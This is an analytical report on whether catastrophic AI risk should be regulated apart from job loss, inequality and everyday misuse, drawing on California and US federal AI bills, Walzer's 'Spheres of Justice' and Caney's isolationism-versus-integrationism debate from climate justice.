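# Should catastrophic AI risk be governed separately from job loss, inequality and misuse?

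## What would be separated or combined

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers catastrophic AI risk separately from other harms. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Catastrophic risk here means roughly the chance that such a model contributes to mass casualties or enormous property damage. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. None of these duties covers automated hiring decisions or the replacement of workers by AI.

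A federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would cover all of these issues together. The law firm Smith Gambrell Russell (2026) described it in March, when it was a 291-page discussion draft, and said it would require annual bias audits of AI used in employment decisions. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* also lists quarterly reports to the Department of Labor on layoffs and other job effects of AI. Under the bill, developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied with a Department of Energy evaluation program, which would study loss of control and weaponization. Other titles cover children's safety online, digital copies of people's voices and faces, and electricity prices near data centers.

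Two people could agree entirely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about which of these is the better kind of law.

### The harms in question

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Each law sets its own threshold. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to help create a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild. The paper does count a permanent dystopia as existential, even though most people might live through its arrival.

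Labour displacement means that machines take over work people did for pay. The evidence so far is mixed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites relative employment declines among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish studies that found almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring.

Inequality differs from displacement because a worker can keep a job and still fall behind the owners of the machines. Inequality here means gaps in income, wealth and power, both between people and between countries. The United Nations panel describes one scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% toward zero.

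Misuse means using AI to do harm. Examples include a scammer cloning a daughter's voice to get money from her father and a terrorist using AI to help make a pathogen.

### Why misuse has no single place

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups scams, deepfakes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, because in each case someone sets out to cause harm. Grouping by intent works well enough for a survey of research, but it is less useful to a legislator, because the harms differ so much in size and in what might prevent them.

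A law that covers only single incidents causing mass deaths would exclude sexual deepfakes, however many victims they have. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. If that rate held across whole populations, there would be millions of victims. A pathogen, by contrast, might harm no one for years and then harm a great many people at once.

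So most people who work on catastrophic risk count help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks as part of their subject, and leave out fraud, deepfakes and harassment. Call these catastrophic misuse and everyday misuse. ("Everyday" refers to the scale of each incident and implies nothing about how badly it hurts the victim.)

Cyberattacks can count as either ordinary misuse or catastrophic risk, and sometimes the same capability enables both. The United Nations panel reports that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Whether such an attack is a nuisance or a disaster depends largely on which machines crash. Some authors also define catastrophic risk more broadly. Hendrycks and colleagues include propaganda, censorship and surveillance among the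 malicious uses that could be catastrophic, arguing that they could concentrate power irreversibly. When the UN panel warns that weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, it gives a single list of malicious uses that ranges from fraud to biotechnology.

People who want to keep "misuse" out of a catastrophe law usually mean fraud and deepfakes. Taken literally, their proposal would also exclude bioweapons, which are one of the main reasons for having the law. The term "systemic risk" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread deployment, including job loss, while in the European Union's AI Act it means large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

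### Isolationism and integrationism, on three questions

In this report, isolationism is the view that catastrophic AI risk should be judged or governed separately from job loss, inequality and everyday misuse. Integrationism is the view that it should be judged or governed together with them. The terms come from the philosophy of climate change, not from foreign policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* uses them for the same two approaches to the ethics of climate change.

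"Judged or governed" covers at least three questions. A person can hold either view on each, and much confusion comes from answering one with an argument about another. Suppose governments are considering a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model.

One question is what moral standard to judge the cap by. An isolationist would ask only how far it lowers the chance of disaster, and perhaps how much people give up in total. An integrationist would also ask who gives up what. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. A cap might keep everyone else behind, or it might let them catch up. The integrationist would consider this in deciding whether the cap is just, while the isolationist may take it seriously but treat it as a separate question.

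Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the statute that creates the cap should contain rules on hiring software, and whether the inspectors who visit data centers should work for the same body that hears complaints about unfair dismissal. These are largely practical questions of expertise, workload and accountability, which a view about justice does not settle.

An organisation campaigning for the cap must decide whether to ask for the cap alone or also for help for displaced workers, and choose its allies accordingly. For a campaign, this decision depends on which request is more likely to succeed.

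A person can consistently want to separate these issues in one respect and combine them in another. A campaigner might want an international treaty that contains only the cap, because every additional clause gives some government another reason to walk away. The same campaigner might favour heavy taxes on AI profits, with the proceeds shared among the whole population, and believe that no treaty would be fair if it left poor countries permanently behind. This person is an isolationist about campaigning and an integrationist about moral principle. A senator might think that preventing mass death needs no theory of fair wages, but put both subjects in one bill to win over colleagues who care only about jobs. The senator would be combining the issues in a policy package, a set of measures that pass or fail together, while still considering them morally separate.

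It is often hard to tell from a public statement why the speaker groups these risks together. When Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts helped release a draft federal bill in June 2026, she spoke of threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Her words are equally consistent with a belief that these threats are morally one subject, a view about good drafting, or a plan for winning votes.

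Some positions that seem to favor governing these risks together are not directly about any of the three questions. The political scientist Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, argues that the field should have an expansive scope because the research and policy work needed for different kinds of risk often overlaps considerably. He thinks it unhelpful to set AI ethics against work on existential risk. This advice is mainly about how researchers should work together, so someone could accept all of it and still want a separate statute for each kind of risk.

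### Arrangements in between

Legislatures can choose arrangements between one statute for everything and complete separation. California is close to complete separation, regulating catastrophic risk and work through different laws. On September 30, 2026, a year and a day after signing SB 53, the state's catastrophic-risk law, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI in the workplace, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, noted that no other American state had such a ban. SB 951 requires employers to add information about AI to the notices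 they already give before mass layoffs when AI or automation substantially causes the job losses.

Xinhua reports that the state's labor federation sponsored both these Senate bills and that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both. If the Chamber had defeated them, SB 53 would still have stood. This independence is the main attraction of separate laws, but it also means that nobody has to consider the two subjects together.

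A legislature could pass one statute on catastrophic risk and another on work, and have a single agency enforce both. The case for sharing a regulator is strongest where skilled people are scarce. The UN panel finds that few countries have people with the skills to evaluate frontier models, and that even many rich ones do not, so a government that can hire only one good team of testers may want that team to serve all its AI laws. But the agency's director would have to divide its time between a backlog of complaints from dismissed workers and a disaster that has not happened. The complaints would probably get attention first, because they come from identifiable people with lawyers. Alternatively, a national security mandate could lead the agency to neglect the workers.

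Another way to combine the subjects is to put them in separate chapters of one law, which members of Congress would accept or reject as a whole. The draft that Trahan released with Jay Obernolte of California, the Great American AI Act, runs to 269 pages, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its four titles: frontier AI, workforce, cybersecurity, and research with international cooperation. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan, the frontier title would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license independent auditors to check whether large developers' plans reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The auditors could do that job without referring to the workforce title.

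Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft also covers these issues in one bill but largely separates their administration, with the Labor Department collecting the job figures and the Energy Department evaluating the models. A December 2025 outline from her office also sent the job figures to Labor, but had frontier developers reporting to the Department of Homeland Security.

The remaining arrangement keeps the agencies apart but requires each to consult the other. For example, a safety agency reviewing a new model that can do most bookkeeping would have to send its findings to the labour department and wait for comments before deciding, but the labour department could not block the release. This duty may change decisions if the safety agency must answer the comments in public, but if it can file them unread, the two bodies are in effect still separate. In a weaker version, agencies only share information.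 Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, for instance, state attorneys general could opt to receive the auditors' reports.

Scientific assessment already has an informal division of this kind. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept the labour market, which one might have expected them to drop too.

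### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can test whether there is a good moral reason to judge catastrophe by its own standard, but it cannot establish which bill will pass. Causal and economic reasoning matters mostly for designing laws. If mass unemployment or concentrated wealth makes a catastrophe more likely, an agency for catastrophic risk that ignores them will miss some of the causes of that risk. This reasoning is often plausible but hard to check, because many of the causal chains involve events that have not happened.

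Arguments about political strategy draw on earlier movements, where it is difficult to separate the effect of a narrow or broad demand from everything else that was happening. Survey experiments are better at isolating such effects because researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or consider different packages. However, they measure what respondents say shortly afterwards, not how legislatures vote. Surveys of experts show what specialists believe and how far they disagree, but not whether they are right. Even if experts rank one risk highly, it does not follow that the risk needs its own statute.

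Existing laws show what legislators have managed to pass and in what form, but the record is only a few years long. A period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that a catastrophe law works, because most years would have passed without one anyway. In arms control, trade and climate policy, negotiators have spent decades making agreements that combine or separate issues, and historians can examine the results. But AI is hard to compare with these fields, partly because it has more than a billion civilian customers, unlike warheads.

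## Walzer's spheres of justice as an argument for and against separation

Anyone who wants to judge catastrophe by its own standard needs a reason not to use one standard for everything. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave a general one in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that medical care, money, public office and honours are different kinds of thing, and that people have different reasons for giving them to one another, so a just society needs several principles of distribution. Walzer does not discuss AI or the distinction between isolationism and integrationism, which the philosopher Simon Caney later drew for climate change. The application to catastrophic AI risk below is this report's own reconstruction.

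### From bread to blocked exchanges

Walzer starts with social goods, the things people create, value and share out together. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, explains that for Walzer, people must attach a meaning to a good before they can have a principle for dividing it. Bread can be food, the body of Christ, or something to offer a guest. If the gods demanded that people burn their bread, it would no longer be obvious that eating was its main use.

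For Walzer, what a good means to people determines how it should be distributed. Most modern people, unlike Achilles, would choose a long, obscure life over a short, glorious one, and they value medicine because it prolongs life and relieves pain. Walzer concludes that care should go to people because they are sick, regardless of what they can pay. A sphere is an area of social life whose goods have their own distributive principle. Love, for example, is a good reason to start a romance with someone but not to appoint them to public office. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) give the main examples in *Sphere transgressions*: medical care is distributed by need, ordinary commodities by free exchange, jobs by merit, and political power by equal citizenship and the capacity to persuade.

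Egalitarians often object to what Walzer calls monopoly, where one group holds nearly all of some good. Walzer worried more about dominance, where people who hold one good can use it to get goods in other spheres. *Spheres of Justice #3* (2019), a reader's notes on the first chapter, quotes his example of politicians. Walzer sees nothing wrong with persuasive people keeping political power, but he calls it tyranny when they use that power to get other things. His general principle is that nobody should receive a good merely because they hold a different one, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive.

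Simple equality would give everyone the same amount of money. Walzer thought it could not last, because people would spend, save and trade their way back to inequality, and a state that kept correcting this would itself become a tyranny. His alternative is complex equality. Suppose voters choose one citizen over another as mayor. The two are then unequal in politics, but not in general, as long as the office does not also bring the mayor better doctors or better schools for their children. Complex equality therefore requires different people to succeed in different spheres. Walzer's "democratic wager" was that intelligence, strength, charm and endurance do not all go to the same people, though he accepted that in a capitalist society it can look as if they do.

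Every society also forbids some trades, which Walzer calls blocked exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a summary of his chapter on money, includes in the list human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, exemptions from jury duty and military service, prizes, and love. Walzer did not want to abolish the market. "The morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar," he wrote, and he thought a merchant who panders to people's desires does no harm if, among other conditions, the cars he sells are not death traps.

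### Separate principles for separate goods

An isolationist could build on this theory as follows.

1. People should distribute each good by the principle that fits its shared meaning.
2. Protection from disaster belongs to the sphere of security and welfare, where the principle is need.
3. Wages and wealth belong to the sphere of money and commodities, and jobs to the sphere of office, where other principles apply.
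4. It is unjust to let people's standing in one sphere decide what they or others receive in another.
5. So lawmakers should set the level of protection from AI catastrophe by need, and should not adjust it for effects on wages, wealth or jobs.

Walzer gives the second premise some support. In a passage that *spheres of justice 5* (2019) quotes, he counts military security and public health as part of the price of social survival, and adds that a society has no real surplus until it has met the needs it recognises. Defence against engineered pathogens belongs easily with these. If the argument works, a regulator should not excuse a developer from a safety test because it employs ten thousand people, or give a very rich developer a harder test than its model warrants.

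But Walzer's sphere covers welfare as well as security. A bookkeeper who loses a job to an AI system and cannot buy food has a claim of need too, and so does someone who needs the police to deal with a voice-cloning scam. Walzer holds that basic welfare services, including police protection, should not depend on money. His theory therefore separates catastrophe from questions about who earns how much and who gets hired, but not from destitution or fraud. This isolationism is much narrower than what most people have in mind when they ask for a law on catastrophe alone.

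The principle of need also does not rank needs against one another. In a 1983 letter to The New York Review of Books, Walzer wrote that a particular society might rightly spend its wealth on defence, drama, education or the cure of souls rather than medicine, and that he did not see how philosophy could determine such priorities. A government that could afford either pathogen screening or longer unemployment benefits, but not both, could not use his principle to choose between them.

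Applying Walzer's theory to catastrophic AI risk requires identifying what people would be distributing. A hospital can treat one patient and turn another away, but if a developer loses control of a dangerous system, nearly everyone may be exposed, and nobody can hand out safety from it in portions. Some protection can be divided, such as vaccines once a pandemic has begun. Walzer's theory still covers shared dangers, since it includes national defence, which has the same feature. The distributive questions are then about who bears the burdens of prevention. Someone has to pay for the testing, some companies will have to delay their products, and some countries may have to do without the newest models.

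Someone must also hold the authority to impose all this, and that authority is a form of political power. People should get it through votes and persuasion, however serious the danger is. Walzer warned that the politicians, soldiers and bureaucrats who run communal provision often siphon off money or use the provision to control people. An agency that could halt any large training run would have plenty of opportunity to do both. Even a law confined to catastrophic risk would therefore have to deal with a second sphere, political power.

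### Control of AI as a dominant good

An integrationist could use the same book to argue the opposite.

1. It is unjust for people to command goods in other spheres merely because they possess one particular good.
2. Control of the most advanced AI may bring wealth, public office and political power.
3. If it does, it is a dominant good in Walzer's sense.
4. A regulator confined to one sphere will not see people converting an advantage there into advantages elsewhere.
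5. So governments should judge control of advanced AI by its effects across the spheres.

Suppose a developer's model passes every test for loss of control and for help with weapons. The developer spends its profits supporting friendly candidates, and once they are in office, it wins contracts to run the tax service and draft new regulations. An agency whose mandate covered only mass casualties would have no grounds to object to any of this.

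Stevens and colleagues make a related argument about the spread of large technology companies into health, education and farming, though they don't address catastrophe. They propose adding a "sphere of the digital" to Walzer's list, with digital products and expertise as its main good. The companies may have earned their lead in that sphere by merit, but the lead becomes illegitimate when it gives them power over medicine or teaching, where they may lack expertise and do not answer to the public as a health ministry does.

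Stevens and colleagues' most useful case is the contact-tracing software that Google and Apple developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software was privacy-friendly, so a regulator concerned only with privacy would have had little to object to, but it also gave the two companies a role in managing a pandemic. They think that checking only for compliance with privacy rules can help such companies expand. They add that hospitals, schools and governments often want the companies to come in, so regulators should look at the buyers as well as the sellers.

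The digital may not be a sphere at all. Hospitals, courts and shops all run on software, and Stevens and colleagues concede that the digital may be more of a layer beneath the other spheres than a separate one. They still treat it as a sphere because doing so helps them see the problem. The same doubt applies to advanced AI, but the argument from dominance can still hold, because it depends on whether controlling the technology lets someone obtain other goods, which is an empirical question. If many developers sell similar models at low prices, controlling one of them will bring much less power than if a single developer is far ahead.

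Walzer's remedy for dominance is stronger boundaries, which is awkward for the integrationist. He wants money kept out of politics and politics kept out of the clinic, rather than one standard for everything. Separate laws on elections, public contracts and competition could block most of what the imaginary developer did. Dominance is an argument for integrated governance only if the separate enforcers would each miss the pattern, or would each see part of it and assume it was somebody else's job. This seems quite likely for a new technology, but a duty to share information might be enough to fix it.

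### Machine learning across the spheres

Philosophers have applied Walzer to computing, mostly to how data moves. Drawing on the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, *FuturICT* (2012) extends the idea of blocked exchanges to information and suggests that keeping spheres of access apart would prevent discrimination. For instance, a patient's records would stay with the people treating the patient and not reach an employer.

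Demichelis (2022), in *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil*, argues that machine learning weakens such barriers by design. Engineers build these systems to find predictive patterns in whatever data they have, which may come from any part of a person's life. Demichelis mentions a Chinese credit-scoring program whose technology director said that someone who plays video games for ten hours a day would be considered idle, though it is unclear whether the program uses such information. In another example, an employer rejects the more accomplished of two job candidates because the other has a healthier diet, and studies link diet to performance. Demichelis thinks the rejected candidate would have a complaint even if the prediction were perfectly accurate, because diet is the wrong kind of reason for giving someone a job.

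Demichelis does not conclude that everyone should keep the spheres separate. Science advances by connecting things that people had thought unrelated, as Maxwell did with electricity and magnetism. So the separation must apply to decisions, not research. An economist may combine data from two spheres to study whether job losses make a society less able to handle a disaster, even if a safety inspector should ignore employment figures when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

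Walzer's theory can also support different standards for a single technology. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, suggests that equality of opportunity may be the right test for models used in economic life, while models used in civil justice may need a blunter test, such as equal outcomes between groups. This is isolationism about moral principle, but one office could still apply both tests.

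Under Walzer's theory, different goods need different standards, but not separate institutions. A public hospital admits patients by need, hires surgeons for their skill and buys bandages at the market price, all under one board. It would be unjust for the hospital to admit patients by their skill or wealth, but not for one board to run it. A single AI agency could likewise apply a standard of need to disaster and a standard of fair treatment to hiring software, and two agencies could share a principle. Officials who handle both subjects might start trading one off against the other, but that is a practical question outside Walzer's theory.

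### Money for workers in return for lighter testing

Suppose the law requires twelve weeks of safety testing before a developer may release a frontier model. One developer offers to put $500 million into a fund for workers who lost their jobs to AI if the regulator accepts four weeks of testing instead. Nobody would pocket the money, and the workers need it. An official who cared only about total welfare might calculate whether the fund was worth the extra risk.

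On Walzer's theory the regulator should refuse. The tests are meant to find out whether the model is dangerous, and the developer's ability to pay has no bearing on that. A poorer rival with a safer model would have to go through all twelve weeks. The developer would be buying an official decision, which is on Walzer's list of things that money may not buy, however good the cause that receives the payment. In the opening of his chapter on money, available as *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)*, Walzer says that one must settle what money can buy before asking how to distribute it. If money cannot buy lighter testing, the regulator should refuse $5 billion as well as $500 million.

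Some critics would want a better explanation than this. The philosopher Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, points out that how people value a good seldom settles whether they may sell it. Someone can regard food as a basic human need and not object to the sale of spaghetti. Someone can likewise regard safety as a basic need and still think developers should be free to buy insurance or hire private auditors. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstands money and is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for it.

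A simpler reason to block this deal is that the people the tests protect are not parties to it. The displaced workers would receive the money, but the risk would fall on everyone a failure could reach, including people in other countries, and neither the regulator nor the workers can consent for them. One can accept this reason without accepting complex equality. *On complex equality* (Arneson, 2016, a copy of a 1990 article) attacks Walzer's theory but still holds that law or custom should block some exchanges, including the sale of votes and jury verdicts.

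Small changes to the offer alter the verdict. If the developer pays for more testers so that the regulator can complete the same tests in four weeks, it has bought speed without reducing safety, though the testers should not report to the developer. A compromise in the legislature is harder to judge. Suppose lawmakers tax every developer to pay for the workers' fund and, in the same bill, cut testing to four weeks for everyone. No developer has bought an exemption, and the lawmakers answer to voters. But if they cut testing only because the industry would otherwise have defeated the tax, wealth has still lowered the level of protection.

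An integrated statute could ban this kind of trade by requiring both the tests and the fund, and forbidding the regulator to accept more of one in place of the other. Separate agencies would not rule out the trade, since a governor in charge of both could arrange it.

### Do people share the meanings?

The argument so far assumes that people broadly agree about what a good means. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied this in his 1983 review of *Spheres of Justice* for The New York Review of Books. Americans fund some medical care through taxes but let the rich buy much better care, and Dworkin asked why only the first practice should reveal what medicine means. He also thought that many issues belong to no settled sphere. When wealthy people buy television time for a candidate, one side says that money is buying office, and the other says that the state should not restrict property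 or speech. The legislative compromise over testing is a similar case.

Dworkin suspected that Walzer tacitly relied on a fixed set of spheres, each of which a society must accept whole or not at all. He also objected to Walzer's relativism, under which a caste system could be just in a society whose traditions accepted it. Dworkin held that "justice is our critic not our mirror". Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, also criticized the relativism and found no clear method in Walzer's book for resolving conflicts over meaning.

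Walzer replied that he assumed no fixed spheres. Investigators have to discover what spheres a society has, the boundaries can move, and some goods may have mixed principles. He also distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People within one tradition may interpret it differently. Americans, for example, argue about affirmative action but all accept that jobs have something to do with talent. Such arguments presuppose a shared meaning, and some interpretations are deeper than others. People from radically different traditions may share no meaning, and then they have to negotiate a political accommodation.

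Dworkin answered that Walzer still had no way to say which interpretation is best, and that if the best one is the one that comes closest to justice, then justice does not depend on convention. Reiner defends Walzer by arguing that he never claimed that citizens agree, only that their understandings belong to a particular culture and remain open to dispute. Reiner says that a critic of Walzer's view of medicine would have to show that Americans do not really value long life, or that valuing it is compatible with selling care like any other commodity. This makes Walzer's method more usable than Dworkin allowed, but many Americans do believe the two are compatible, and it is hard to see how interpretation alone could prove them wrong.

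The problem is worse for advanced AI because a shared meaning has had so little time to form. A frontier model can be a consumer product, a research tool and a possible weapon. Someone who thinks of it as a product will look to the rules for unsafe cars, while someone who thinks of it as a weapon will look to military security. Walzer's approach can make both comparisons more careful, but it gives us no way to choose between them. So an isolationist who says that AI catastrophe simply belongs to the sphere of security is taking a side in the dispute over what AI is.

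An alternative to relying on shared meanings is to look for general principles, as Dworkin recommended. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies John Rawls's principles of justice to AI in parole, welfare and lending. These principles require equal basic liberties, fair opportunity, and inequalities that work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. If lawmakers extended them to frontier AI, they would have to consider how a safety rule affects the worst off when judging whether the rule is just. This supports integrationism more directly than the argument from dominance does, but only for people who accept Rawls's theory.

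Catastrophic risk also crosses borders, while the social meanings on which Walzer bases justice belong to particular societies. If Americans and Chinese people understand the danger in quite different ways, Walzer's advice is to negotiate. He told Dworkin that politics must sometimes substitute for justice, but that critics can still condemn terms that one side has imposed on the other.

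## The climate justice debate over isolating one issue

The labels isolationism and integrationism come from a debate about how to share the burden of stopping climate change, which also crosses borders. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, started from an estimate that humanity could emit a trillion metric tons of carbon between 1750 and 2500 and still have a 50% chance of avoiding two degrees of warming. People had already emitted about half of that. Caney took a limit like this as given and asked how to divide the right to emit the rest.

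An isolationist works out climate duties without considering poverty, trade, development or health, while an integrationist treats emissions as one part of a general account of global justice. Caney distinguishes this disagreement from the question of whether each climate duty (cutting emissions, building sea walls, compensating victims) should have its own principle or one principle should cover them all. A person could apply one principle to every climate duty and still ignore poverty, just as a legislature could cover loss of control and bioweapons in one law and leave out jobs.

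Stephens (2022), in *Beyond Climate Isolationism*, uses "climate isolationism" to mean framing climate change as a discrete scientific problem that needs technological solutions, and argues that this framing has led to policies that worsen economic and racial injustice. An isolationist in Caney's sense need not accept this framing. For example, Caney counts giving every human being an equal right to emit as isolationist, but it is hardly a technological solution.

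### Equal shares of the atmosphere

That proposal, the equal per capita view, is the best-known isolationist answer. Its supporters disagree about whether emission rights belong to individuals or states, and about whether to deduct a country's past emissions from its future share. Caney is an egalitarian himself and objects only to applying equality to emission rights in isolation. He rejects four arguments for doing so.

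One argument for giving everyone the same emissions permits is that justice guarantees everyone a minimum standard of living, and that everyone needs the same emissions to reach it. But a person who depends on medical equipment needs more electricity than a healthy neighbour, and a person in a cold place needs more heating.

Another argument appeals directly to equality. Egalitarians disagree about what should be distributed equally, and the main candidates are welfare, resources and capabilities. But they generally want people's total shares to be equal and do not require equality in every item that contributes to them.

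The other two arguments concern natural resources. The first is that everyone should have an equal share of these because where they lie is a matter of luck. That reasoning applies to oil, land and minerals as well as the atmosphere. The philosopher Steve Vanderheiden sometimes narrows the claim to resources outside any state's territory. Caney replies that these also include deep-sea minerals, fish stocks, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Equal shares of their total value could leave one person with more emission rights and another with more fish.

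### Substitutes for a permit

Caney uses this to challenge isolationist views in general. If justice concerns a person's total package of goods, there is no reason to give one item its own principle. Someone with fewer permits could have more money or better schools instead. He sets two limits on such substitutions. More of something else can't make up for a severe lack of food or sleep, and the mix of goods should reflect people's own choices as far as possible.

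An isolationist might answer that permits are like food, because people have to emit to cook and keep warm. Caney replies, in his other general challenge, that people need the cooking and the warmth, which they can often get without the emissions. Suppose A may emit one ton of carbon dioxide and B only three quarters of a ton, but the state has improved B's energy efficiency so much that both get the same amount of energy. Supporters of equal shares would have to call this unfair to B, which Caney finds very odd. Some substitutes are worse than fossil fuels, for instance because a foreign supplier is unpredictable, but extra permits or money could make up the difference.

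Caney allows that some goods may be exceptions. The economist James Tobin argued for distributing certain goods equally whatever else people have. No amount of money would make it fair to give one citizen fewer votes than another, because equal votes express equal standing. Caney thinks permits are more like holidays or larger houses, which carry no such meaning. Tobin also discussed food stamps, and vouchers that parents can spend only on their children. Caney sees vouchers as a way of getting goods to the right people, which a government can use whatever its theory of justice.

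His own method is to start with what everyone, including future people, is entitled to, check that the natural world can support it, and then work out which emissions those entitlements require. A clinic, for example, needs electricity to refrigerate vaccines, but the electricity may not need to come from coal. Several combinations will usually remain, so a political process has to choose among them.

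Isolationists also argue, on practical grounds, that governments disagree so deeply about global justice that bringing it into climate talks could cause deadlock. Caney replies that this would at most make it unwise to act on the right principle, not make the principle wrong. He also doubts that deadlock would follow, because China would refuse a deal that ignored its development and negotiators could agree on a moral minimum without agreeing on an ideal.

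A related argument for treating climate in isolation is that climate negotiators have no authority over trade or poverty. Caney answers that a body with power over one good can still consider how much people have of other goods. Climate negotiators could give poor countries extra emissions permits to sell. Similarly, an AI safety agency with no power over wages could still consider who would pay for its rules.

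### Defences of equal shares

Torpman (2020), in *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*, treats equal shares as a local principle, which covers only emission permits and lets governments use other principles for everything else. Governments could divide the permits equally and then correct the remaining inequalities through taxes. Torpman thinks permits are a poor tool for that correction and money is a simpler one, because to use permits, officials would need to know what different people already have, what they need, and how well they can turn emissions into a better life.

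Torpman also argues that equal shares would help the poor more than critics suppose. If the division takes past emissions into account, poor countries get extra permits. Bangladeshis emit about half a ton each per year, so they would have many permits to sell. Counting emissions where people consume goods rather than where they make them would help poor exporting countries further.

This shows that someone can support equal permits without being indifferent to poverty. It is less clear why the permits should be equal. If taxes will correct the overall distribution afterwards, many unequal divisions would lead to the same result, so equality has to be defended as simpler or as a political compromise, a case Torpman does make. But the correction may never happen. Torpman quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach, who observe that states have shown no interest in negotiating a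 multilateral treaty on foreign aid. That is a reason to keep aid out of a climate treaty, but also to doubt that anyone will deal with it later.

McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, gives a more positive reason for equal shares. Many people believe that the countries that industrialised early used too much of the atmosphere and should pay for it. This belief depends on a limit on total use, a fair share for each country within that limit, and a rule that countries bear the costs of exceeding their shares. Caney says it makes no sense to speak of a fair share of emissions alone, but without such shares nobody can say who took too much. McLaughlin points out that Caney's own earlier work on making polluters pay relied on fair shares.

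An integrationist could try to calculate each country's fair share of emissions by considering them together with other goods. Each share would then change over time with the country's wealth and its access to other energy, and the integrationist would have to reconstruct these changes for the whole industrial era. For much of that era, many poor countries had no industry, so emission permits would have done little for them without trade or transfers of technology. The integrationist could instead charge countries in proportion to everything they had emitted. But this treats all emissions alike, and the integrationist originally objected that some matter far more to people's lives than others.

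McLaughlin assumes that global egalitarianism is correct. He concludes that egalitarians should not derive the terms of a treaty directly from their theory. They can adopt a more workable rule if it identifies who should pay under today's institutions, tends to reduce inequality, and has a good moral reason for any departure from equality. Equal shares might qualify, though he does not defend them fully. He makes a good case for giving one good its own rule. His argument gives much less support to the idea that the good is morally separate, since the rule must still tend to reduce inequality.

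### Trivial, or loaded?

McLaughlin (2023), in *Integrationism, practice-dependence and global justice*, had already proposed dropping the word integrationism. He argued that the view is trivial on one reading, because almost everyone agrees that a principle for climate policy should not push people into destitution. On other readings, it relies on unstated commitments that its opponents reject. He thinks the real dispute is over whether principles of justice should depend on interpreting existing social practices, such as international trade.

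Caney (2018), in *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, had already separated two versions of integrationism. A moderate integrationist has a specific principle for one kind of burden but lets other considerations qualify it. For instance, a court might punish speeding according to how far the driver exceeded the limit, but make an allowance for a medical emergency. A strong integrationist has no specific principle for climate burdens and counts them in the total package. Caney defends the strong version. McLaughlin's charge of triviality applies best to the moderate version, and his charge of smuggling to the strong one. Both charges are relevant to the claim that AI safety policy should "take account of" jobs, because almost nobody would deny that claim and it could mean either version.

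Kniess (2024), in *Internalist and Integrationist Theories of (Global) Justice*, defends a rival view, internalism, in which the principles of justice for a domain depend on the relationships within it. Walzer's appeal to social meanings is one version. Other internalists look for the purpose of a practice, or ask which rules its participants could not reasonably reject.

Kniess finds Caney persuasive about emission rights but denies that substitution proves strong integrationism. If Swedes have worse schools than Finns, and Finns could make up for it with something else, it does not follow that the Finns owe the Swedes anything. That depends on whether justice applies to a single package shared by Swedes and Finns, which internalists deny.

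An equal split of the gains from trade between a rich country and a poor one looks unfair, which seems to support the integrationist. But Kniess compares this with trade between a rich country and an even richer one, where an equal split seems much less objectionable. The comparison suggests that the first split troubles us because one country is severely poor. Internalists may also be able to condemn that split from within the practice of trade, since the poorest countries taking part could have a valid complaint against the rule of equal division.

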